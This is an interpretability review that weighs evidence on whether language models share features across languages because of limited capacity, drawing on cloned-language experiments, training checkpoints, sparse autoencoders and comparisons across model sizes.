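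In their English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, for example, a thousand English exposures raised accuracy on the English questions by 49 percentage points, and a thousand Arabic exposures raised it by 0.312. The score is 100 × 0.312 / 49, or 0.64%, so a thousand Arabic exposures raised accuracy about as much as six English ones. Averaging this with the score for the other direction gives 0.9%.

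| Languages | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |

When both copies of English had identical text apart from the invented facts, the score was still only −0.1%. The score reached 99% when Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to have almost identical vectors, so the measure can detect sharing.

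The negative scores are noise around zero. For English and Arabic at 360 million parameters, the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and Gaber and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, so the differences within the table mean little, including the apparent rise for English and Arabic in the larger model. The straight-line formula also fits only roughly, because accuracy levels off after several hundred exposures. A formula that allows for this fits better, but Gaber and colleagues think it isolates the effect of the other language less reliably. This second formula gives scores below 0.2% for the clones and for English and Arabic, at both sizes.

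A study of English and Persian suggests the same conclusion. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian training text and made the wrong answers hard to rule out by association. Very little knowledge then transferred from English to Persian.

### The same structure, learned twice

In Gaber and colleagues' models, the token vectors of the two copies were arranged similarly, although matching tokens did not have similar vectors. The researchers compared about 36,000 frequent tokens in one copy with the same tokens in the other, on scales where 0 is the score expected from random pairing and 1 is a perfect match. Matching tokens scored 0.01, so the vector for "apple" in one copy was hardly more like the vector for "apple" in the other than like that of any other word. The overall shapes of the two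 sets of vectors scored 0.68. A token's ten nearest neighbours within its own copy also largely matched those of its counterpart, with a score of 0.65.

They then used 80% of the tokens to fit one linear map from the first copy's vectors to the second's. On the remaining 20%, the map raised the similarity of matching tokens to 0.56. In the model with 7 billion parameters, mapping raised the similarity from 0.01 to 0.51.

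The model had learned the structure of English vocabulary twice, once for each copy, in different orientations. Its vectors for the two copies resembled each other about as much as vectors from separately trained models did. Researchers can often map the representations of one single-language model onto those of another.

This can happen because a token's vector depends on the contexts it occurs in. The two copies have the same pattern of contexts, so training arrives at similar distances between words in both. But rotating every vector in one copy by the same amount would leave those distances unchanged, so the copies can have matching distances without lining up. Training starts each copy from different random vectors, and no passage contains both copies, so training never directly compares a word with its counterpart. Both copies pass through the same layers, which could process them more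 efficiently if the vectors lined up. However, moving one word towards its counterpart probably brings little benefit until many others have moved too.

Common structure in the data is therefore not enough to produce a shared feature. Two copies of English have the same regularities, including any natural latents, and a model can learn them in each copy without connecting them. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that representations converge, and here they converged inside a single model but did not merge. Separate features for two languages are therefore weak evidence that the languages lack common concepts. When a model does share a feature, something besides the common structure must explain why the model has one copy of it rather than two.

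Gaber and colleagues also gave matching tokens identical starting vectors and then trained them separately. The vectors drifted apart, and the score was 78.6%, or 84.6% when the copies had identical text. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training works against alignment, but that may be too strong, since the vectors were still very similar after training (0.94) and most of the sharing survived. Two vectors that receive updates from different passages should drift somewhat. Even so, strong pressure to save parameters should have kept the two copies together, since they began with the same vectors.

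### Whether the models were short of capacity

A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that these models had spare capacity, so they should score near zero if limited capacity causes sharing. Gaber and colleagues used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation, but developers often train on far more. Gaber and colleagues also say that capacity did not limit their models, because adding Arabic improved English perplexity from 20.51 to 19.53.

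Howe and Wingate (2026) ran a harder test in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They trained models with 1.1 million to about a billion parameters on 131 billion tokens, 6 to 5,000 times the compute-optimal amount for those sizes, and used up to eight copies of English. At every size, the loss levelled off at a higher value with more copies. For a model with 14.7 million parameters, the loss was 3.93 with one copy and about 4.09 with two.

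Keeping the copies separate used up capacity in these models. When Howe and Wingate replaced the second copy with random tokens, the model predicted English as well as if it had trained on English alone. Russian text or a second copy of English made its English predictions worse. The harm therefore came from the structure in the other text, which the model learned with parameters it could have used for the first copy.

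When matching tokens started with the same vectors, the loss fell to the level of a model with one copy. Merging the copies was therefore possible and would have improved predictions, but models that started from ordinary random vectors did not merge them, even when trained thousands of times longer than usual. This is the strongest evidence so far that a shortage of parameters is not enough to make a model share features. Its main limitations are that most configurations had only one run and that the models read only 64 tokens at a time.

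Weight decay, which in theory favours sharing in a model of any size, did not merge the copies either. Varying it between 0 and 0.2 changed the final loss by less than 0.03.

Capacity pressure may still help once the text shows which tokens correspond. Howe and Wingate replaced some of the text with pairs, each a passage followed by the same passage in another copy of the language. The models quickly learned to translate, but with two to five copies this hardly improved their predictions on ordinary text. With eight copies and enough pairs, the loss dropped sharply. In the model with about a billion parameters, this happened only when pairs made up half the text. When pairs made up three quarters of the text, strong weight decay lowered the number of copies required from eight to six.

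One would expect a threshold like this if a model merges its copies only when storing them separately takes up too much capacity. But additional copies also create more routes through any shared pathway, so Saxe and colleagues' learning race would favour sharing too. Howe and Wingate don't identify a cause.

### Facts and features

Another objection is that recalling a fact is different from sharing a concept feature. To answer a question about Arqous in the second copy, a model has to recognise a rare name that it has learned only in the first. It could fail and still use one feature for smallness in both copies. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model, English predictions improved even though facts did not transfer between the languages, so the model did share something useful across them.

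The failure to share extends beyond facts. Schäfer and colleagues' perplexities and Howe and Wingate's losses measure how well models predict ordinary text, which they should do better if they can reuse grammar and word meanings. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested a grammatical rule that depends on the hierarchical structure of sentences. Models trained first on a language that showed the rule, then on one that gave no direct evidence for it. They carried over almost nothing when the languages had no tokens in common, but about 1,000 common tokens were enough to restore the effect late in training. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) taught models to answer questions and judge inferences in English, then tested them in other languages. For every language pair, models did worst when the two languages had no tokens in common.

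Clones also show signs of partial sharing. Howe and Wingate's model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight copies as with one. If training on one copy had not helped the model with the others, it should have needed about eight times as many, since each copy had an eighth of the text.

This may happen in the middle layers. In Schäfer and colleagues' even mixture, the activations for matching tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.88 at layer 4, compared with 0.55 at layer 1 and −0.21 at layer 12. The similarity at layer 4 looks like a shared representation, but the comparison has no baseline of unrelated tokens, and activations within a layer often point in similar directions whatever the text. The low similarity of the gradients also suggests that the model used its parameters differently for the two copies. Neither Schäfer and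 colleagues nor Gaber and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for individual shared features, so the copies could have shared some.

### Why the tiny models merged their copies

Dufter and Schütze's small model largely merged English and Fake-English. Even at the input layer, a word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its counterpart 88% of the time, whereas in the larger cloned models the vectors for a word and its counterpart were almost unrelated. Different ways of measuring sharing therefore don't fully explain the difference in results.

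Other differences between the experiments seem more likely to be responsible than the two that would fit the capacity explanation, the small model's size and its 100 passes through the text. Howe and Wingate's smallest models were about as small and trained on vastly more text, and their copies stayed largely separate.

One factor is the training text, since the small model's score depended heavily on training on the same sentences in both languages. Identical text can't be sufficient, because it didn't help Gaber and colleagues' clones, but their training used billions of tokens rather than many repetitions of a short book.

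A second difference is that the small model relied on links between English and Fake-English, such as shared position embeddings. Links can also have a large effect in bigger models. When Gaber and colleagues let two copies of English use the same tokens for the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, the score rose from −2.6% to 59.9%. For English and Arabic, they used a dictionary to rewrite each Arabic word with the tokens of an English word with the same meaning. The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, but only to 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary. The number of parameters outside the token vectors was the same each time.

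The training task might also matter. Dufter and Schütze's models filled in hidden words using the text on both sides, while the models of Schäfer, Gaber and Howe and their colleagues predicted the next token. K and colleagues' models, which also filled in hidden words, transferred almost as well without common tokens as with them. Dufter and Schütze did not try next-token prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the links.

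Models may also separate languages when the language of a text is obvious and useful for prediction. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on invented facts in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain this range, since the models were similar in size and all did so well within each language.

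Transfer was worst when some answers were more common in one language than in the other, because the model could then use the language to help guess the answer. Transfer improved when Blum and colleagues added facts to balance the answers, without increasing the number of facts stated in both languages. It also improved when they made the languages harder to tell apart by splitting the text into characters. Training for ten times as long did not help.

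Cloned languages are an extreme case of the conditions that Blum and colleagues describe. A single token identifies which copy a passage is in, and knowing the copy rules out half the vocabulary as the next token. Training therefore strongly favors learning this distinction early, before the model has learned much about what the words mean.

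## How sharing develops during training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints from one run all have the same number of parameters, but later ones have learned more. If a shortage of parameters causes sharing, a model should represent languages separately at first, while it has spare parameters, and share features between them as those run out. Saxe and colleagues' learning race suggests that shared pathways should instead dominate early, because they learn faster.

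A rise in alignment during training doesn't show whether limited capacity causes sharing. A model that has not yet learned what "casa" means can't represent it in the same way as "house", so alignment starts low whatever the cause. Better evidence is whether the model first learns a concept separately in each language and, if so, when it merges the versions.

### From Spanish neurons to English text

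Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for such a sequence in BLOOM, a family of models trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. They mainly studied BLOOM-560M (560 million parameters) and repeated the main tests on BLOOM-7B1 (7.1 billion). Few checkpoints of either model are public, so they also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages and saved checkpoints much more often.

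One study first tested how easily a simple classifier could identify a text's language from the model's activations at one random token. In BLOOM-560M at step 1,000, the classifier did well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had fallen to 57%. At that step, accuracy rose from the first layer to layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then recovered in the last layers, where the model has to produce a word in the right language.

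Riemenschneider and Frank then searched for neurons that detect particular concepts. They took 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected at least 100 English sentences containing each, along with 1,000 that did not. They machine-translated all the sentences into the other languages. For each concept in each language, they scored every neuron on how well its activation separated the two sets of sentences.

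If the same neurons detect earthquakes in Spanish and in Chinese, their scores in the two languages should be similar. Riemenschneider and Frank tested this by correlating the scores across neurons, counting how many of the top 500 neurons the two languages shared, and estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing the scores in one language reduces uncertainty about those in the other. All three measures rose between steps 1,000 and 400,000. At step 400,000, an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons. Chance would give less than 1%, since the model has roughly 100,000 such neurons. Some of the overlap may come from names or topics that recur in the translated sentences, but that wouldn't explain why it grew mostly in the middle layers (10 to 17).

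They also tested what these neurons do. They used only Spanish sentences to find the 500 best neurons for a concept, then set those neurons to the values they typically have when the concept is present and let the model write without a prompt.

| Training step | Text read so far (approximate) | Output with neurons found from Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 billion tokens | Mostly punctuation |
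| 10,000 | 5 billion tokens | Mostly Spanish |
| 100,000 | 52 billion tokens | Mostly English, then Chinese and Spanish |
| 400,000 | 210 billion tokens | Mostly English |

At step 10,000, the earthquake neurons made BLOOM write Spanish sentences about tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, they made it write English ones about earthquakes in Japan. This is good evidence that the neurons for a concept were tied to a language at first but not later. However, Riemenschneider and Frank counted only the language of the output, and they use examples to support the claim that it stayed on topic. The output language also depends on the training data. Neurons found from Swahili text led to hardly any Swahili output at any checkpoint, presumably because BLOOM saw so little Swahili in training.

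Most of the merging happened fairly early. Alignment clearly increased between steps 1,000 and 100,000 but barely changed after that, although the model had read four times as much text by step 400,000. If pressure on capacity was still growing, it had little further effect.

In Riemenschneider and Frank's own model, some alignment appeared much earlier. By step 512, the model had begun to use similar neurons for the same concepts in related languages. It had then seen 16,384 passages, or about 33 million tokens even if each passage was 2,000 tokens long. A model with 257 million parameters is very unlikely to have reached its capacity on so little text. This early alignment may be superficial, since related languages often spell words alike. But a shared script doesn't fully explain it, because Germanic and Romance languages were more aligned with each other than with languages such as Swahili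 and Zulu, which also use the Latin alphabet.

### The compression hypothesis

Riemenschneider and Frank explain their results as compression. They hypothesise that a model first memorises text in each language. Once its limited capacity prevents pure memorisation, it develops representations that take up less space by leaving out language-specific information. This adds a sequence of stages to Dufter and Schütze's capacity explanation. But the study does not measure how much the models memorised or when they ran out of capacity.

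The idea of two stages comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It describes the best representation Z of an input X for predicting a target Y as the one that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much accurate prediction is worth. A good representation keeps what helps to predict the target and drops everything else about the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks learn in two phases. During a short fitting phase, the representation gains information about the target. A longer compression phase follows, in which it loses irrelevant information about the input.

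Even if this theory is right, it does not predict shared features. A language model has to continue a French text in French, so the text's language is relevant information that the model must keep. It could have one feature for smallness and another for French, or a single feature for smallness in French. Both arrangements carry the same information about the text, so the formula gives them the same value. The theory also concerns how much information a representation holds about its input, not how many parameters the network uses to compute that representation. The rise in mutual information that Riemenschneider and Frank found is not a sign of the compression phase, because they measured it between languages, not between the model's input and its activations.

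Researchers also disagree about whether networks generally go through a compression phase. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued in 2018 that it depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the phase appeared with functions that level off at both ends. When the same network used ReLU, which levels off only at the bottom, only the last layer compressed, and that layer still used a function that levels off at both ends. But Gabrié and colleagues found compression with ReLU in 2019, in tasks where part of the input was irrelevant, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Compression may also not be needed for good performance on new data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results on supervised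 networks inconsistent and cites work on deep linear networks that generalised without compression.

Those studies used small networks on simple tasks. In language models, there is more evidence for the two phases, but not for the capacity explanation. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its representations first gained information and then slowly lost information about the input as the prediction error levelled off. Late in training, smaller models compressed little. If a shortage of parameters drove compression, small models should have compressed the most. BLOOM-560M and Riemenschneider and Frank's own model are far below the size at which Conklin and colleagues saw clear compression, so something other than this compression probably merged their languages.

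### Grammar features across three checkpoints

Features offer a closer view than neurons, but training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries whose entries are hard to match. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore uses a sparse crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, with one dictionary for all of them. Each feature has its own direction in each checkpoint, but its strength on a given piece of text is the same across checkpoints.

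They applied it to the middle layer of a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens of training. To find features that matter for grammar, they used pairs of sentences in which only one sentence's verb agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. The table gives each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, for features that matter in English and French.

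| What the feature detects | Languages | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| The word "that" | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| "Boss" and its translations | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Proper names | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

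Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for single languages merge into multilingual ones as training goes on. The English verb feature fades, and the multilingual feature for names becomes important late. But the "boss" and relative-pronoun features already mattered as much at 6 billion tokens as at 55 billion, so some sharing began early. The method can't show a merger directly, because a feature has the same strength for a given text at every checkpoint and so can't start out English and become multilingual. If features merged, some would lose importance while another gained it, but the same would happen if the model dropped one way of handling grammar and learned a different one.

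They also took the ten most important features for each of six languages and counted how many the languages had in common. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion and much higher at 341 billion. The model was about as accurate on the grammar test at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, so it merged features for a task it could already do. Of the study's results, this one fits the capacity explanation best, though the dip at 55 billion tokens is unexpected if pressure on capacity only grows. Riemenschneider and Frank found little change in alignment over roughly the same period in a smaller BLOOM model. The results may differ because the first study compared ten grammar features, while Riemenschneider and Frank compared all the neurons' scores for nouns.

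Hindi and Arabic stayed largely separate, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, depending on the verb's aspect (for instance, whether an action is complete), and the important Hindi features carried more information about both. A single feature for agreement in English and Hindi would therefore lose information. The model seems to have merged what the languages had in common and kept the rest separate, which suggests lossless merging more than forced merging.

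Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift from specific to general features in models with only one main language. In Pythia-1B, features at 1 billion tokens detected particular strings, such as the ending "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion, one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". The model has about a billion parameters, so the shift had begun by about 4 tokens per parameter, a fifth of the compute-optimal ratio. Models apparently become more abstract as they learn, whether or not they have to fit several languages, and they start long before they are likely to run short of capacity.

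### English's share of the training text

Harrasse and colleagues' study of cross-layer transcoders bears on whether the mixture of languages matters more than capacity. They compared four separately trained models, each with about 178 million parameters and trained on 3.55 billion tokens. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They report that the overlap between English features and those of other languages ranged from about 77% to 84% across the models. These figures do not show how sharing changed as any one model trained.

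A feature counted as French if it was active on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the text sequences that activated it were in French. The overlap is the percentage of French features that are also English features. But by this definition a feature could be both only if exactly half of its sequences were French and half English, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published percentages must therefore rest on some other rule, and it is hard to know what they mean. In the model trained on 90% English, the overlap was 86.6% for Chinese and Arabic but 78.1% for French and German, which is odd for a measure of common structure because French and German are more closely related to English. Features this frequent also tend to mark the language of a text, so they may reveal little about concepts such as smallness.

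If the rise is real, model size can't explain it, because all four models had the same number of parameters. The balance of the data is a better explanation. As English went from 20% to 90% of the text, each of the other languages fell from 710 million tokens to 89 million. A language with so little text has more to gain from features the model has already learned from English. Schäfer and colleagues similarly found much more transfer between cloned languages in a 90/10 mixture than in an even one.

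Limited capacity could still explain the effect of imbalance if the balance between languages affects how they compete for parameters. When French is rare, separate French features reduce the average error very little, so training is more likely to use those parameters for English. Testing this requires varying both model size and the mixture to see whether the effect of imbalance disappears in large models. In Schäfer and colleagues' clones, the benefit of imbalance was greatest in the largest model, which counts against this account.

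Sharing doesn't require a dominant language, however. Harrasse and colleagues used an entropy score to measure how multilingual features were, and features in the middle layers scored highest in all four mixtures. The same was true of a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

### When models begin to share

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Riemenschneider and Frank's conclusion. The researchers examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages, and found shared concepts from early in training, with no strong sign of a language-specific stage before that.

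Their method replaces one concept with another in the middle of a translation. They ran prompts asking for translations of "mill" between languages such as Polish, Spanish and Finnish, and averaged the model's activations at the last token of the word. Then they asked the model to translate "skirt" from French into English and replaced its activations with the averaged ones. If the average represents the concept regardless of language, the model should write "mill". For most language pairs and checkpoints, this worked at least as well as asking the model to translate "mill" directly. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, activations averaged over many languages also worked at least as well as activations from English alone, even early in training.

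The two studies conflict less than they appear to. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, and most of the merging in BLOOM-560M had happened by that point in its training. EuroLLM could therefore have had a language-specific stage that ended before its first checkpoint. Its training data also included translated text from the start, which may have caused it to develop shared features sooner.

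EuroLLM is more useful for testing what happens later in training. Its training continued to 4 trillion tokens, raising the amount of text per parameter from about 28 tokens to about 2,350. This should have increased capacity pressure considerably, but Körner and colleagues describe the shared concepts as relatively stable, with gradual refinement. Translation into and out of languages with less data improved in the last tenth of training, just after the developers changed the training mixture to include translations between many languages, rather than mainly to and from English. Körner and colleagues think these translations may explain the improvement, although the developers increased the share of high-quality text at the same time.

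Factors other than capacity also matter early in training. Von Rad and colleagues trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens. Alignment generally rose throughout training, but models with a better tokenizer already had higher alignment after 2 to 5 billion tokens.

Sharing does not always increase steadily during training. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) compared BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For properties such as grammatical number, it identified the 50 most informative dimensions in each language and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap rose at every checkpoint only in the largest model. In the smallest, it dropped almost to zero at step 600,000. That model also became worse at English then, so the drop probably isn't specific to sharing. Wang, Minervini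 and Ponti acknowledge that a damaged file may be the cause, and Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of this model as apparently corrupted.

The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, as the capacity explanation predicts. But some of the difference is due to chance, because two random sets of 50 dimensions overlap by an average of 4.9% in a model with 1,024 dimensions and only 2.4% in one with 2,048.

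Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1, including a rise in alignment between languages, concentrated in the middle layers. This is rough evidence against limited capacity as the cause. If BLOOM-560M merged its languages because it lacked capacity, BLOOM-7B1 should have merged them much later, since it has almost 13 times as many parameters. BLOOM-560M did most of its merging within 52 billion tokens. If it reached its capacity at about that point, BLOOM-7B1 would have needed around 660 billion tokens to reach its own, nearly twice as many as it was trained on.

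This counts against the capacity explanation, but not decisively. BLOOM-560M might have run out of capacity after only 5 billion tokens, in which case BLOOM-7B1 could also have run out during its training. With so few checkpoints, a delay in the larger model would be easy to miss. The two models' levels of sharing are not directly comparable, because Riemenschneider and Frank used only 100 of the 200 concepts for BLOOM-7B1, and the top 500 neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger network.

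None of the studies of checkpoints changed a model's capacity while holding the rest of its training fixed, so late merging in any of them could reflect better learning rather than a shortage of capacity. Dufter and Schütze's enlarged BERT aligned its two copies of English late in training, when it still had far more parameters than it needed, but Howe and Wingate's small models remained largely unmerged even after training for thousands of times longer than usual. Besides using up more of a model's capacity, longer training on real languages exposes it to more names, numbers, borrowed words and bilingual passages that link one language to another. Howe and Wingate's cloned languages had no such links unless the researchers added them.

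## How sharing differs between smaller and larger models

If models share features because they lack room for separate copies, a larger model trained on the same text should share fewer of them. Few groups can afford to train a series of large models to test this, so most of the evidence comes from models that companies built for other reasons. In most of these comparisons, the larger model shares at least as much as the smaller one.

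### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The "opposite of small" prompts show that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares some features across languages, but not how common such features are. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They then measured the overlap between the features active in each paragraph and those active in its translation. If an English paragraph activates 400 features, its French translation activates 350, and 250 of these are the same, the two texts activate 500 different features in total, and the overlap is 250/500, or 0.5. Because some features are active in almost any text, they used the overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

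Features near the model's input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much more often shared. Overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

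The capacity explanation predicts the opposite, but this comparison covers only one pair of models, and Anthropic does not identify the smaller one. The two may have been trained on different text. The smaller model may also be worse at Chinese, which would explain why the gap was widest for language pairs that include Chinese.

Overlap also seems to depend on how well a model has understood a text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to the measure after noticing that longer texts scored higher, which might happen just because each feature has more chances to fire by accident. To test this, they compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, and then the last sentences, which are not longer on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude, as a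 preliminary result, that the model builds up a richer representation as it reads. If they are right, a more capable model would score higher on this measure even if it organised its features in the same way as a less capable one.

### One language in two scripts

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one script into the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same words and grammar but different tokens, so they are close to a naturally occurring cloned language. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used them to compare five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne used sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features for every model and measured how much the features active at the last token overlapped between the two versions of each sentence.

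| Sentences compared | Overlap at 270 million | Overlap at 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47–0.49 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, two versions of the same sentence overlapped hardly more than two unrelated sentences did, so most of that overlap had nothing to do with meaning. The gap between matching and unrelated sentences grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest. For paraphrases, the gap grew from about 0.06 to 0.27, even though the raw overlap stayed flat. A small model may well use the same features for many different things because it has too few parameters, but the overlap that depends on meaning increased with model size.

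The Gemma models merged the two scripts much more than Howe and Wingate's models merged their copies of English. Real Serbian text has links between its scripts that the English copies lacked, such as numbers, web addresses and pages that mix both scripts. Karne used only 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Changing script is also a much smaller step than changing language.

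### Toxic text and new facts

Alibaba's Qwen team used *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its set of sparse autoencoders, to look for features that detect toxic text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B across 13 languages. For each language, they compared how often each feature fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples, and kept the ten features with the largest difference at each layer. They then measured the overlap in these features between pairs of languages.

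Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related languages, especially European ones. It was somewhat stronger and more stable in the larger model. Classifying text in the other languages using features found in English also worked well in many of them, particularly with the larger model. But toxicity is a narrow test, and some of the features may detect particular insults or names that appear in several languages.

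A larger model also seems better at using a fact learned in one language to answer questions in another. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) taught models about films, songs and sports matches from at least six months after the models' training data ended. They discarded anything a model already seemed to know, trained the model further on documents in one language, and asked it multiple-choice questions in five. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the training language that the model also answers correctly in another.

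Six models of roughly similar size scored between 0.57 and 0.75 on average. Within model families, larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size helped less. Some of the gain could come from better guessing, since each question has only four options and a capable model can rule out unlikely ones. However, the benefit of size was also clear on questions about sports results, which are harder to guess than the theme of a song.

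All of these models probably had enough capacity to store the new documents, which described only 80 films, songs and matches. Their scores probably depend more on whether they had already learned to connect the languages. Larger models should have transferred less if spare capacity led them to keep languages apart. In Gaber and colleagues' models, by contrast, transfer was close to zero at both 360 million and 7 billion parameters, so size alone does not create these connections.

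### Differences between model families

Models of about the same size can differ more in how much they share across languages than small and large models from the same family do. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model. They used autoencoders that activate exactly 128 features at a time, and counted how many of these were the same when the model worked on one problem in two languages.

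They also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, the geometry-invariant version, with an extra reward for assigning similar features to the same problem in different languages. The ranges below cover the layers they tested.

| Model | Parameters | Shared features, ordinary autoencoder | Shared features, with the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87–96% | 85–94% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 11–62% | 16–67% |
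| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4–6% | 1–17% |

Sharing changed from layer to layer in nearly the same way in the two Qwen models, although one has more than twice as many parameters as the other. Gemma and Llama differed the most, although they are much closer in size. The number of parameters therefore explains little of the variation here. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more, but the families also differ in their training text, and every family except Qwen is represented by a single model.

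About 90% of Gemma's active features were the same whichever problem it was solving. Those features can't be specific to the mathematics, so Gemma's figure is less impressive than it looks. Across the models, the most consistently shared features tended to mark the end of a sentence or the step from reasoning to answer.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features have the same function in both languages. They replaced the strengths of the shared features in one language with those from another and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Strengths from the same problem usually changed the prediction less than strengths from a different problem (86% of comparisons) or shuffled strengths (93%). The shared features therefore carry some information interchangeable between languages.

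The result depends substantially on the autoencoder. In Phi, the extra reward raised the shared fraction from at most 17% to as much as 39% without changing the model. The reward did not always make the features more interchangeable. Swapping improved at only 7 of the 17 layers in Llama and got worse at all 16 in Gemma.

### Whether models use the shared features

The best causal evidence about shared grammar comes from Brinkmann and colleagues, who studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90% of Llama's training text was English, while Cohere built Aya to support 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle layer. They then estimated which 32 features influenced the classifier most.

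Up to half of these features were the same from one language to another. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Brinkmann and colleagues then set to zero every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. In Llama, this lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which is near chance. Zeroing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. A fairly small set of widely shared features therefore accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

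A classifier can rely on information that the model ignores, so the researchers also changed features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely affected other grammatical concepts. Sometimes the change had no effect or produced nonsense, partly because they had to push features well beyond their normal strength.

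Both models have 8 billion parameters, so this experiment shows that shared features matter but not whether a larger model would have fewer. Brinkmann and colleagues note that sharing has a drawback, because languages use the same grammatical category in different ways. Separate features could capture these differences but would require more parameters. If limited capacity explains sharing, a larger model should therefore first split the features whose use differs between languages. An average over all features could easily hide this, because sharing could fall for those features while rising for the rest.

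### The capacity of the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder has limited capacity too. Suppose a model represents smallness in English and in French as two perpendicular directions of equal length. An autoencoder with room for only one direction could learn the one halfway between them, which captures half of the squared length of each. The model would then appear to have one shared feature when it has two separate ones.

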